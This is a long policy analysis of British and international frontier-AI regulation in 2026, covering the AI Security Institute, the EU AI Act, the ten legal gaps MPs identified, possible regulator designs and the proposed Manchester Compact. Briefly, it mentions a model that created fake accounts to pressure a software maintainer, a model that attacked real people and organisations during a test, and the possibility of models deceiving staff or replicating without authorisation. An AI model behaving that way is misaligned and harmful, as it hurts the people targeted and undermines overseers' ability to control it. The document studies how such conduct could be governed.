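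The EU has also reportedly passed an amending law that delays its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in hiring, to December 2027, and its rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### Has the Commission used its powers?

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the AI Office, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their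 documents ready.

The power to demand documents is the mildest of the new powers, but it goes further than what the BIST Committee could do when Anthropic refused to hand over METR's unredacted report. If the AI Office needed the same material to check whether Anthropic was complying with the Act, it could demand it and fine the company for refusing, though Anthropic might argue that research methods fall outside the Act.

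The AI Office has also set up a tool for whistleblowers, a complaints tool for the public and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. There is little public evidence so far that it has made a company hand over a model, or of how good its evaluations are.

The Hugging Face break-in showed the weakness of the EU's system just before enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for ignoring it. The break-in also may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, which concerns harm such as death, damage to property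 or disruption of critical infrastructure.

### China, South Korea and Japan

China requires official clearance before a company offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, whereas the UK does not require a company to notify anyone before launching one. Under Chinese interim measures in force since August 2023, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can require the provider to explain its training data and methods, and can have a service suspended.

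The Chinese authorities mostly look for different dangers than Britain does. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that providers should test for, starting with content that threatens the state or the socialist system, then discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A model could pass these tests and still be excellent at hacking. The 2023 measures also don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public. Official guidance in 2025 discussed loss of control and help with weapons, but it isn't binding. Unlike Britain, China has the power to stop a release, but Britain publishes far more about whether models, including Chinese ones, can break into networks.

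South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers both ordinary and frontier AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country whom officials can contact and, if necessary, pursue. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them.

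The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won (about £15,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would barely notice such a penalty, so the law depends on companies caring about their reputation and access to the Korean market. It still shows that a country smaller than Britain, with no control over the American developers, can write duties for frontier models into law.

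Japan chose a path closer to Britain's. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harm and offer guidance, but the Act has no penalties. Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, which works mainly on guidance and standards. British ministers could point to Japan as another advanced economy that avoided binding rules, although Japan, unlike Britain, has put its approach into a statute.

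### Does Britain lead in testing?

The AI Security Institute is probably the best government testing body among those that publish their work, given how many models it has tested and how difficult its cyber ranges are. Supporters of the British approach often go further and call it the best in the world. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but doesn't give the other bodies' budgets.

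It's much harder to compare the institute with organisations that work in secret. The NSA's tests under the executive order are classified, but it has enormous expertise in hacking and may well be better than the institute at measuring what a model could do to a defended network. There is good evidence that the institute leads in published research and in the range of risks it covers. Claims that it also leads in the sensitive work that matters most to national security lack that support.

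The institute's lead is also partly due to problems at its counterparts. The American centre could catch up fairly quickly if it got a permanent director, a secure budget and permission to publish again. This is because it is closer to the developers, and the US government is unlikely to ask them to withhold models from it.

### Does the EU have enough testers?

The EU is usually criticised for having strong powers but too few people to use them. The best evidence for this is the size of the unit responsible for frontier models, which had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If each model needed 80 weeks of one person's time, the figure used earlier to estimate the British institute's needs, 36 people working 44 weeks a year could examine about 20 models a year, but would have no time left to read companies'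 documents, investigate incidents or defend a fine in court.

The comparison with the British institute's 100 technical staff is a little unfair, because the AI Act makes companies do most of the testing and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. A small team can also get a lot of information from a formal question if a company faces a large fine for lying. It is plausible that the EU lacks testers, but a headcount from July isn't enough to establish it, especially as the AI Office has had only four months to demonstrate its capacity.

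Other parts of the EU's system are behind schedule. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact for enforcing the AI Act, according to 高, although the deadline was in August 2025. The delay mostly affects high-risk uses, which national authorities oversee, and it suggests that putting a law into practice can be harder than passing it.

Britain could not match the EU's leverage over AI companies by passing an identical law, because the EU has about 450 million people to Britain's 69 million or so, and a company loses far more by leaving it. Even so, companies delay or withhold more releases in the EU than in Britain, and they would presumably be even quicker to withhold a model from Britain if it imposed the same demands.

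### How much does American jurisdiction matter?

The evidence of influence over developers is strongest for the United States. Companies appear to have complied with the June export order and the September request. All six signatories of the September commitment are American. If the US government and the EU AI Office made conflicting demands about an unreleased model, it's unclear which the developer would obey, but the US government could do the developer much more damage.

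This influence has mostly served American security rather than public oversight. The US government's test results are secret, and its plans depend heavily on the president's priorities. Americans may learn more about how dangerous a new model is from the British institute's website, or from documents that California requires, than from the federal government.

The United States does not control every frontier developer either. American officials had no power to review Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, before its release. Its weights are already public, so neither an export order nor a European fine can recall it.

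## Which legal powers are missing, and who should hold them?

The British government can't make a company hand over a frontier model for testing, report a serious incident or delay a release. In its report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked ministers to close these gaps. Most of the missing powers would probably work best if held by a new regulator that takes technical advice from the AI Security Institute. The regulator would have far more control over what companies sell in Britain than over what they build abroad.

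### The ten gaps

Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as the work of their opponents. On 13 October the MPs questioned AI researchers, then company representatives, then officials including Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

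Grouped by function, the ten gaps are:

| Function | Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Harms and acceptable risks | An official decision on how much danger is too much |
| Seeing | Access to models | A power to demand a model for testing |
| Seeing | Incident reporting | A duty to tell the government when something goes badly wrong |
| Seeing | Whistleblowers | Enough protection for staff who report dangers |
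| Verifying | Evidence before release | A duty on companies to show that a model is safe enough |
| Verifying | Independent verification | A check on companies' claims by someone else |
| Stopping | Internal use, training and containment | Rules for models that the public can't use yet |
| Stopping | Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Stopping | Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can undo |
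| Redress | Liability | A clear route to compensation for people a model harms |

A model can fail a safety test only if someone has decided what counts as failing, and under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own limits. In the institute's virus study, a frontier model multiplied novices' odds of writing a workable protocol by 4.7, and no minister has said whether that is too much help. The committee thinks decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Turning those decisions into legal limits would be hard. The confidence interval in that study ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so if the legal limit had been a fourfold increase in the odds, a regulator could not have been sure that the model had exceeded it.

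The interruption of September 2026 is the best evidence for a power to demand access, because the institute missed at least one important model and could not insist on seeing it. The case for compulsory incident reporting is less obvious, because companies did tell the government about that summer's break-ins. But Hugging Face was outside OpenAI and could have noticed the attack without being told. If a company catches a model deceiving the company's own staff, outsiders may never find out unless the company has to report it.

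Before the October hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published questions it might ask the companies (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). One was whether firms would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and signs that human control might be failing. Such a duty would cover near misses, which tend to be left out of laws that define an incident mainly by the harm it causes.

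Employees may be the only people who know about a near miss. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the MPs he had felt pressure "to mince my words a bit" in public and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from release. Steven Adler, another former employee, described resistance to calling the technology "dangerous", but accepted that the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024. Their evidence shows pressure to soften opinions, but does not show that OpenAI hid an incident.

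British employment law already protects workers who report lawbreaking or a danger to health and safety. But releasing an untested model breaks no law, so a worried employee would have to report it as a danger, which is harder to show before anyone has misused the model. And most people who build frontier models work in America, where British employment law generally doesn't protect them.

The MPs treated evidence and verification as separate gaps, and a law would need to deal with both. If companies had to publish safety evidence but nobody checked it, the company that wrote most confidently would look safest. Letting evaluators check only what a company chose to claim would allow it to avoid scrutiny by claiming little. Anthropic's refusal to show the committee METR's full report, after the MPs had finished their own, illustrates the verification gap.

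In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI emergencies*). A power over sales alone would leave much of this gap open. All the incidents that Narayan described to Parliament in September happened in testing or development, so a ban on selling the models would have prevented none of them. An order to stop an open-weight model is useless unless it comes before release.

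Redress is difficult because several people may share the blame. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because surgeons have to postpone an operation. The criminal is probably abroad and hard to identify. The family could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to show that it owed the patient a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the death. No British statute defines careful development of a frontier model, so the court would have to decide what it involves.

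### The bill the committee wants

The committee of MPs proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause a model's training or stop its deployment. It thought no single approach would be enough and described five that may be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international agreement.

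Targeted rules specify exactly what a company must do, but they don't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A rule about biological weapons would not have covered the model that created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. A general duty to prevent harm would cover it, though a company might not know in advance how much care was enough.

British law on workplace safety relies heavily on a general duty. Since 1974 employers have had to protect people as far as is "reasonably practicable", and an employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar rule for AI would give companies a strong reason to run every standard test and keep the results. It would offer less protection against dangers that even careful companies don't know how to test for.

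Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already asked for new duties on developers in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), examined problems with existing protections before, during and after deployment. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the report's 20 recommendations would put due diligence duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, is the MP behind the proposed "last-resort powers" to shut down AI systems.

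The human rights committee dealt largely with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Regulating those problems would mean overseeing thousands of ordinary businesses. A frontier model regulator would have perhaps a dozen companies to oversee, and would need experts in hacking and biology. One body could do both jobs, but everyday complaints about matters such as discrimination and privacy would probably take up most of its time.

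Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so the formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him at the Liaison Committee. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. The prime minister set out four principles:

- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to intervene.
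- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI should serve good purposes, and powerful models should go to "good actors".

Byrne told Burnham that his ideas echoed the committee's report, and their aims are similar. But Burnham offered them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", and within a week his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a British law on frontier AI. The government seems to accept much of the committee's diagnosis while resisting the legal powers to act on it.

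### One unsafe release under four designs

Suppose an American company plans to launch a model in two weeks. The institute's testers find that anyone who gets past the model's filters can use it to shut down a typical hospital network. The company thinks its filters are good enough, and a rival is about to launch.

Under the present voluntary system, the institute tells the company and warns ministers. The company may delay the launch, or it may add another filter and launch on time. If someone gets past that filter a week later, the company can patch it and the National Cyber Security Centre can warn hospitals, though some will act too late. In the system's favour, the institute found the problem only because the company volunteered a version without safeguards. But if Washington had asked the company to wait before sharing it, the testers might have seen nothing until after the launch.

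If Parliament had given the institute itself the power to stop releases, the institute could have ordered a delay on the day its testers confirmed the result, without explaining the work to another body. This is the fastest design. But the company would have known from the start that anything it showed the testers might lead to an order, and its lawyers might have limited the testers' access to what the law required.

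As the regulator, the institute would also be judging its own work. It could block a product because of a test that it had designed, run and marked, and tests sometimes contain mistakes. In July 2026, a model attacked real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. If the institute had been the regulator then, it would have been responsible for investigating an accident it had helped to cause.

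If a separate regulator held the power, the institute would pass on its finding and the regulator would ask the company for its side. The Act might allow an immediate pause of up to 30 days, require a reasoned decision before the pause ends, and let the company appeal to a tribunal. Someone who didn't run the test would then decide whether it justified the order. This would take longer and need a second group of people who understand the evidence. The Tony Blair Institute has pointed out that many existing British regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI. A new regulator with the same weaknesses would just repeat the AI Security Institute's advice.

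Aviation offers a precedent for keeping the two jobs apart. In Britain, one body investigates air accidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame, and another regulates airlines. Pilots and engineers can therefore speak more freely to investigators than to someone who might take away their licence. The separation would be less complete for AI, because the institute would have to tell the regulator about a model that could shut down hospitals. It could still keep minor findings and early research between itself and the company.

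Licensed private auditors are the fourth option. The company hires an auditor from an approved list and can't launch until the auditor signs a certificate. This system can grow quickly because new firms can enter the market when demand rises. The problem is that the company pays the auditor. If a competent auditor would mistakenly pass an unsafe model one time in five, a company that could try three auditors and use the best result would get a pass about 49% of the time, assuming the auditors' mistakes were independent.

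A good licensing law would therefore have someone other than the company choose the auditor, or at least make the company disclose every audit it started. A regulator would still have to license the auditors, punish careless ones and act against any company that launched without a certificate, so private auditing can reduce a regulator's work but can't replace the regulator.

A separate regulator looks like the best of the four options. It keeps the power to punish away from the institute, whose work depends most on companies' candour, and gives companies that disagree somewhere to argue their case. Licensed auditors could do the routine checks, leaving the institute to examine the most dangerous abilities. This conclusion depends on the regulator being able to act within days. If it took six months to decide, it would be better to give the powers to the institute, despite the drawbacks.

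Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, has suggested a simpler rule that would bar companies from selling untested models in Britain. The rule matters most when officials are slow, because a model cannot go on sale until it has been tested. If a regulator only has the power to stop a model, the model goes on sale whenever the regulator fails to act in time.

A sales bar would make any shortage of testers much more disruptive, because it would delay launches. If testers could examine 20 models a year and companies wanted to launch 30, ten models would be waiting after one year and 20 after two. The law would need a deadline for the testers and a lighter process for small updates. It would also have to cover models that companies give away, since a ban on sales alone would miss open-weight releases.

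### What could a British order do to a foreign company?

The committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain can still set conditions for selling a model to British customers, as it does with other foreign products. It can also fine a developer's British business and give orders to British organisations that use the model.

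Ministers have already proposed a power of the last kind, in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill published in August 2026. The amendments adapt the powers Britain used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister could order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict, disable or remove what they had already installed. The government would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, but not the supplier.

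If this power covers AI suppliers, it could keep a dangerous model out of British hospitals. An order to a British hospital company or electricity supplier is also much easier to enforce than one to a developer in California. But ministers could use the power only on national security grounds, and the secrecy would make it hard for Parliament to judge whether they had used it well. The bill was still going through Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

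How well any of these powers protects people depends on who would suffer the harm. Keeping a model that gives dangerous medical advice off the British market protects people in Britain fairly well. But a British ban does little against a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, because a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a hospital in Leeds. To prevent that, the developer has to delay the launch everywhere.

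A power to demand information could be more useful to Britain than a power to ban models. A British regulator would struggle to enforce a worldwide delay, but it might cause one by publishing good evidence of a danger. If the evidence showed that a model could shut down hospitals, for example, other governments and the developer's own customers would find it hard to ignore.

The power to pause training is the hardest to use against foreign developers. It could bind a company that trained models in British data centres, and perhaps the London staff of Google DeepMind, but not one that trained them in Texas, so the public should not expect it to stop the next American or Chinese model. Including it in the bill would still make sense if Britain expects to host more training later.

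### Would companies withhold models or stop cooperating?

Reynolds fears that companies would respond to a British law by keeping their best models out of the country. Smith illustrates this with a case from October 2026, when someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If British defenders get such tools later than everyone else, attackers may find some flaws first. MPs have raised a related concern about relying on allies for critical technology, and criticised the government's "opportunistic approach" to international agreements on science and technology, as Times Higher Education reported.

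A law could avoid most of this harm by letting security teams use a model while the regulator examines it. Companies already release some of their strongest models to approved organisations first, so they know how to do this.

The risk of a wider withdrawal depends on what Britain requires. California and the EU already make the leading developers write safety frameworks and risk assessments. If a British regulator accepted the same documents, complying would add little to a company's costs. Tests required only in Britain would be more expensive, and a company might reasonably decide that a market of 69 million people wasn't worth the expense. The power to block a release would worry companies most, so the Act should limit it to severe dangers and provide a quick appeal.

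Companies seem willing to accept some kind of law. OpenAI has called for British legislation. Burnham told Byrne that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry thought "intervention is needed". But a company that supports legislation in general can still lobby hard against a clause that lets someone block its product, so ministers can't infer much from either statement about support for the powers that the MPs want. After the October hearing, Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be.

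Officials also worry that enforcement would damage the trust that testing now depends on. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The concern is reasonable, because a company can obey a legal demand and still be unhelpful, for example by sending its model on the last permitted day and answering only the questions it has to. Under the voluntary system, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, which legislators might not have thought to require.

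But goodwill didn't secure access in September. An Act could guarantee a minimum, such as access to the model itself and a version without safeguards for a fixed number of weeks, and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. It could also stop the regulator from fining a company based on early research the company had volunteered, unless the research revealed a serious danger. Confidentiality rules would help too. Telecompaper reports that the government already plans to limit international sharing of information under the cyber bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

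### Would the rules age, and what would they cost?

An AI law could be out of date before it took effect. Ministers introduced the cyber bill in November 2025, and Parliament was still amending it a year later. At the institute's five-month doubling time, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would have grown more than fivefold in that year. A limit based on the computing used in training goes out of date especially quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

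The committee concluded that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace. Parliament could put lasting duties in the Act, such as testing for severe dangers and reporting incidents, and let the regulator update the tests and thresholds. This would give MPs less control over the details. Smith criticised the government's October amendment on AI for a similar reason. Parliament could limit the problem by requiring a vote on major changes, or by making the powers expire after three years unless MPs renewed them.

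The economic objection is easier to quantify. The committee cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. That would mean up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

If a new law meant that British businesses always got new models one month late, they would run a month behind on that path. Output would be about £3.2 billion a year lower at the top estimate and about £1 billion lower at the bottom estimate. Those sums are large compared with the institute's budget, but they are probably too high. They assume that all the benefit comes from having the newest model, and most businesses take far longer than a month to adopt one.

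The MPs argue that good rules would help growth, because people won't adopt a technology they don't trust. By the same calculation, if a serious accident made businesses put off using AI for a year, the loss would be twelve times that from a month's delay. Nobody knows how likely such an accident is, or how much a British law would reduce the risk. Still, the calculation suggests that the UK could afford a short delay for a few very capable models, but not a slow process covering every AI product.

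### Independence from companies and ministers

When the institute changed its name in February 2025, it had a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, warned that superficial scrutiny in the name of security could lead to military AI systems being approved before they were ready. She argued that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

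The AI Security Institute doesn't certify systems, but a company can still mention its work with the institute to reassure customers. The institute also risks losing access if it distances itself from companies, because they decide what it may test. A legal right of access would make independence easier, since the institute could publish an unwelcome result without fearing that it would be denied access to the next model. Critics who want evaluators to be independent of companies therefore have a good reason to support statutory powers.

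Another difficulty is that senior people move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's adviser on AI, chairs ARIA, the public agency that funds risky research. In 2026 Anthropic appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. In her letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI.

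She asked Narayan what assessment officials made before letting Clifford keep the post, and what would stop him from passing on commercially valuable information, even by accident. She also asked whether a conflict could be too serious to manage through recusal, which means leaving the room when a conflicting subject comes up. Her letter doesn't allege that Clifford did anything improper. Recusal works well for an occasional conflict, but the chair of an agency with so many AI projects might have to leave the room often.

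Lord Booth-Smith, who represented Anthropic at the October hearing, was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street when Sunak's government founded the institute. Companies want people who understand government, and a ban on all moves from government to industry would make it harder to recruit experts into public service. A new regulator could instead require its senior staff to wait a year or two before joining a company they had overseen, and pay them enough to make the wait tolerable. It could also bar its board members from holding any paid role in the industry.

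Ministers also have conflicts of interest. They want investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington, so they might be reluctant to delay an American model. The institute is in the prime minister's department, and only convention protects its judgement. An Act could give the regulator's chair a fixed term, let a select committee approve the appointment, and require ministers to give written reasons if they overruled a decision. It could also fund the regulator through a compulsory levy on developers, so that no company could withhold money because it disliked a finding. If the levy raised £60 million a year, split equally among six companies, each would pay £10 million.

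How much risk the public has to accept is a political choice, so ministers should set the limits openly. The independent regulator should then decide whether a particular model exceeds them. This would also make it clearer who is to blame when something goes wrong.

### Building an assurance industry instead

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in November 2026, proposed that the institute reduce its dependence on early access. After the events of September, they looked for work that neither the companies nor Washington could interrupt. They suggested, among other things, that the institute help build a British assurance industry of firms that test AI systems and check claims about them.

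Britain already has the beginnings of an AI assurance industry, which supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, according to figures that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. In a 2025 roadmap they also cite, the government estimated that the industry could reach almost £20 billion a year by 2030 if ministers gave it enough support. That would require growth of well over half every year, which is very optimistic for an industry whose customers mostly don't have to buy its services. The government has set up an £11 million fund to encourage new methods.

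The institute would support these firms with Inspect, its free testing software, which could become the industry standard. A new firm wouldn't have to build its own tools, and could hire people who already knew how to use Inspect. The certification Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose would matter most for critical services, where the government may want a British firm to do the testing, but it would also help firms win private contracts. They accept that ministers would have to deliberately widen the institute's remit, because the institute is currently a research body.

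Their plan fits the way organisations use AI. A hospital needs to know whether a model works safely with its own records, staff and software, and it can't learn that from a test done before the model's release. British firms could do that work with the hospital's permission, even if Anthropic or the White House objected. They would also gain experience that a future regulator could draw on if Parliament decided to license auditors.

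But a private firm has no more right than the institute to see an unreleased model, and much less influence with the company that built it. A firm working for a hospital could find that a model gave bad advice about patients, but without access before launch, it could not have warned anyone that the same model could help a criminal shut the hospital down.

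## Can international agreement supply what British law lacks?

An international agreement could include a promise from the American government not to keep new models from British testers, which Parliament can't supply. But a treaty would put no new duties on companies under British law until Parliament passed an Act to carry it out. Ministers will nevertheless seek common safeguards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, before introducing any AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

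### Burnham's four principles

Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI to the Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026, the day after the institute's directors wrote to him about the pace of AI. A cyber-attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. The principles are in the transcript Byrne published, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives them in slightly different words.

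The first is human control "at every level". AI must do what people want, and people must be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. A company would have to monitor the agents it uses internally as well as its products, and be able to stop them quickly. British law requires none of this. The nearest rules are in California's law, New York's law (from January 2027) and the EU's voluntary code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that all three require plans for managing the risks of internal use. But a company largely writes its own plan, so a weak plan may be easy to follow. The paper also notes that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

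The second principle, transparency, would require developers to tell governments and the public what they know about risks, and to report incidents rapidly. Burnham gave no deadline for these reports. The largest developers will need a reporting system anyway to meet the deadlines in California and New York. Britain's cyber bill will require victims of serious attacks, rather than developers, to report them within 24 hours.

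Under the third principle, independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", could check whether developers are managing risks effectively. A company would have to open its systems and records to people who might criticise it. The European Commission can already insist on access to a model, but the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. The six companies that signed the White House's joint commitment in September also promised independent audits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. Burnham didn't say who would choose or pay the experts, which matters at least as much as where they work.

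The fourth principle, "AI for good", is the hardest to turn into a rule. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors and keep them from bad ones. In practice, a company would have to check its customers, release its strongest models in stages and maintain safeguards against misuse. Anthropic already does much of this with its Mythos models, but no British law requires it. Taken literally, the principle would rule out releasing a dangerous open-weight model, because nobody can check everyone who downloads it.

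It also leaves open who decides which actors are good. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which temporarily excluded Britain's own defenders.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham first proposed a global AI agreement on 22 September, offering Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). By 30 November the proposed agreement was called the Manchester Compact. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026, and Burnham wants members to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027 (ABC News, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries.

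G20 leaders usually agree joint declarations, which no court can enforce. Alongside its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. That could be stronger than a declaration, because a convention is usually a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it.

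If ministers waited for a successful summit in November 2027 before introducing a British bill, and the bill took a year, companies would have no new duties before late 2028. The cyber bill has taken longer than a year.

### The institute's work on standards

Before the Miami summit, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. It laid the groundwork on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which covers the new challenges frontier developers face, the technical practices and controls they most urgently need, and how the institute will help establish them. The paper argues that AI's rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially because dangers now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. British law hardly covers the development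 stage.

The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", though the practices could later inform formal technical standards. This is a sensible way to start, because the institute needs companies' cooperation to find out what works.

Detailed standards would make Burnham's principles much more useful. Two governments that promise rapid incident reporting can mean different things by it unless they agree on what counts as an incident and when the reporting period begins. A standard has no legal force on its own, but a government could refuse to buy models from developers that don't meet it, and a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful developer does.

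The institute has competition from a standards body that OpenAI said in September it was working on with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is the American body that oversees brokers and investment firms. That body is private, but American law requires most brokers to join it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Without such a law, an AI version would have little power over a company that chose to leave.

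California may also set the standard in practice, since it already has a law to apply. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) predicts that how the state implements that law will affect AI governance around the world.

### What the network of institutes has done

The institute already works with its counterparts through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India aren't members.

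In July 2025 the institute reported on an international joint exercise to improve tests of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. A year later the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, which is meant for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to:

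- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
- make results comparable, by controlling how models produce answers and how testers score them;
- improve a model's set-up until the test shows what it can really do;
- run tests, keep proper logs and track down faults.

This work is dull but valuable, since two countries could easily disagree about the same model just because one had given it a better scaffold.

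Individual members have published advice too. Canada's institute argued for sharing test methods as openly as possible while withholding dangerous details, such as weapons-related data and successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Singapore's advice covered testing whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them. The network plans more guidance, particularly on agents.

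None of this gives the network the power to demand access to a model. Each member has only the powers its own country's law provides, and most, including Britain, can only request access. The EU can demand access, but its AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information only with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. The AI Security Institute isn't a regulator, so it might not qualify.

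Britain's closest partnership shows how fragile voluntary agreements can be. In April 2024, AISI announced that the British and American institutes would test models jointly and share research, staff and access to models. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release that year, and in July 2026 they jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Two months later, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI. The 2024 agreement was made during Joe Biden's presidency, which may help explain why it did not prevent this request.

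The partnership is also uneven. ABC News reports that the American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

The best argument for an international agreement is that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. A rule that both governments enforced would apply where companies train models, so it could stop a dangerous model before anyone in Britain was exposed to it. It would also treat rivals equally. If only one country's companies had to pause, the other's could gain ground, so neither government wants to go first.

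In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but that it needs the US and China to take part.

There are reasons to doubt that it will get them. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official said in early September that Washington would press G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Trump wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that US-China relations on AI were getting worse. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact.

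The American position has softened since then. The White House's joint commitment, signed at the end of September, overlaps with Burnham's first and third principles. Trump might therefore sign a compact with voluntary audits but reject one that created an international inspectorate. China is more likely to have difficulty with the fourth principle, because its developers release so many open-weight models.

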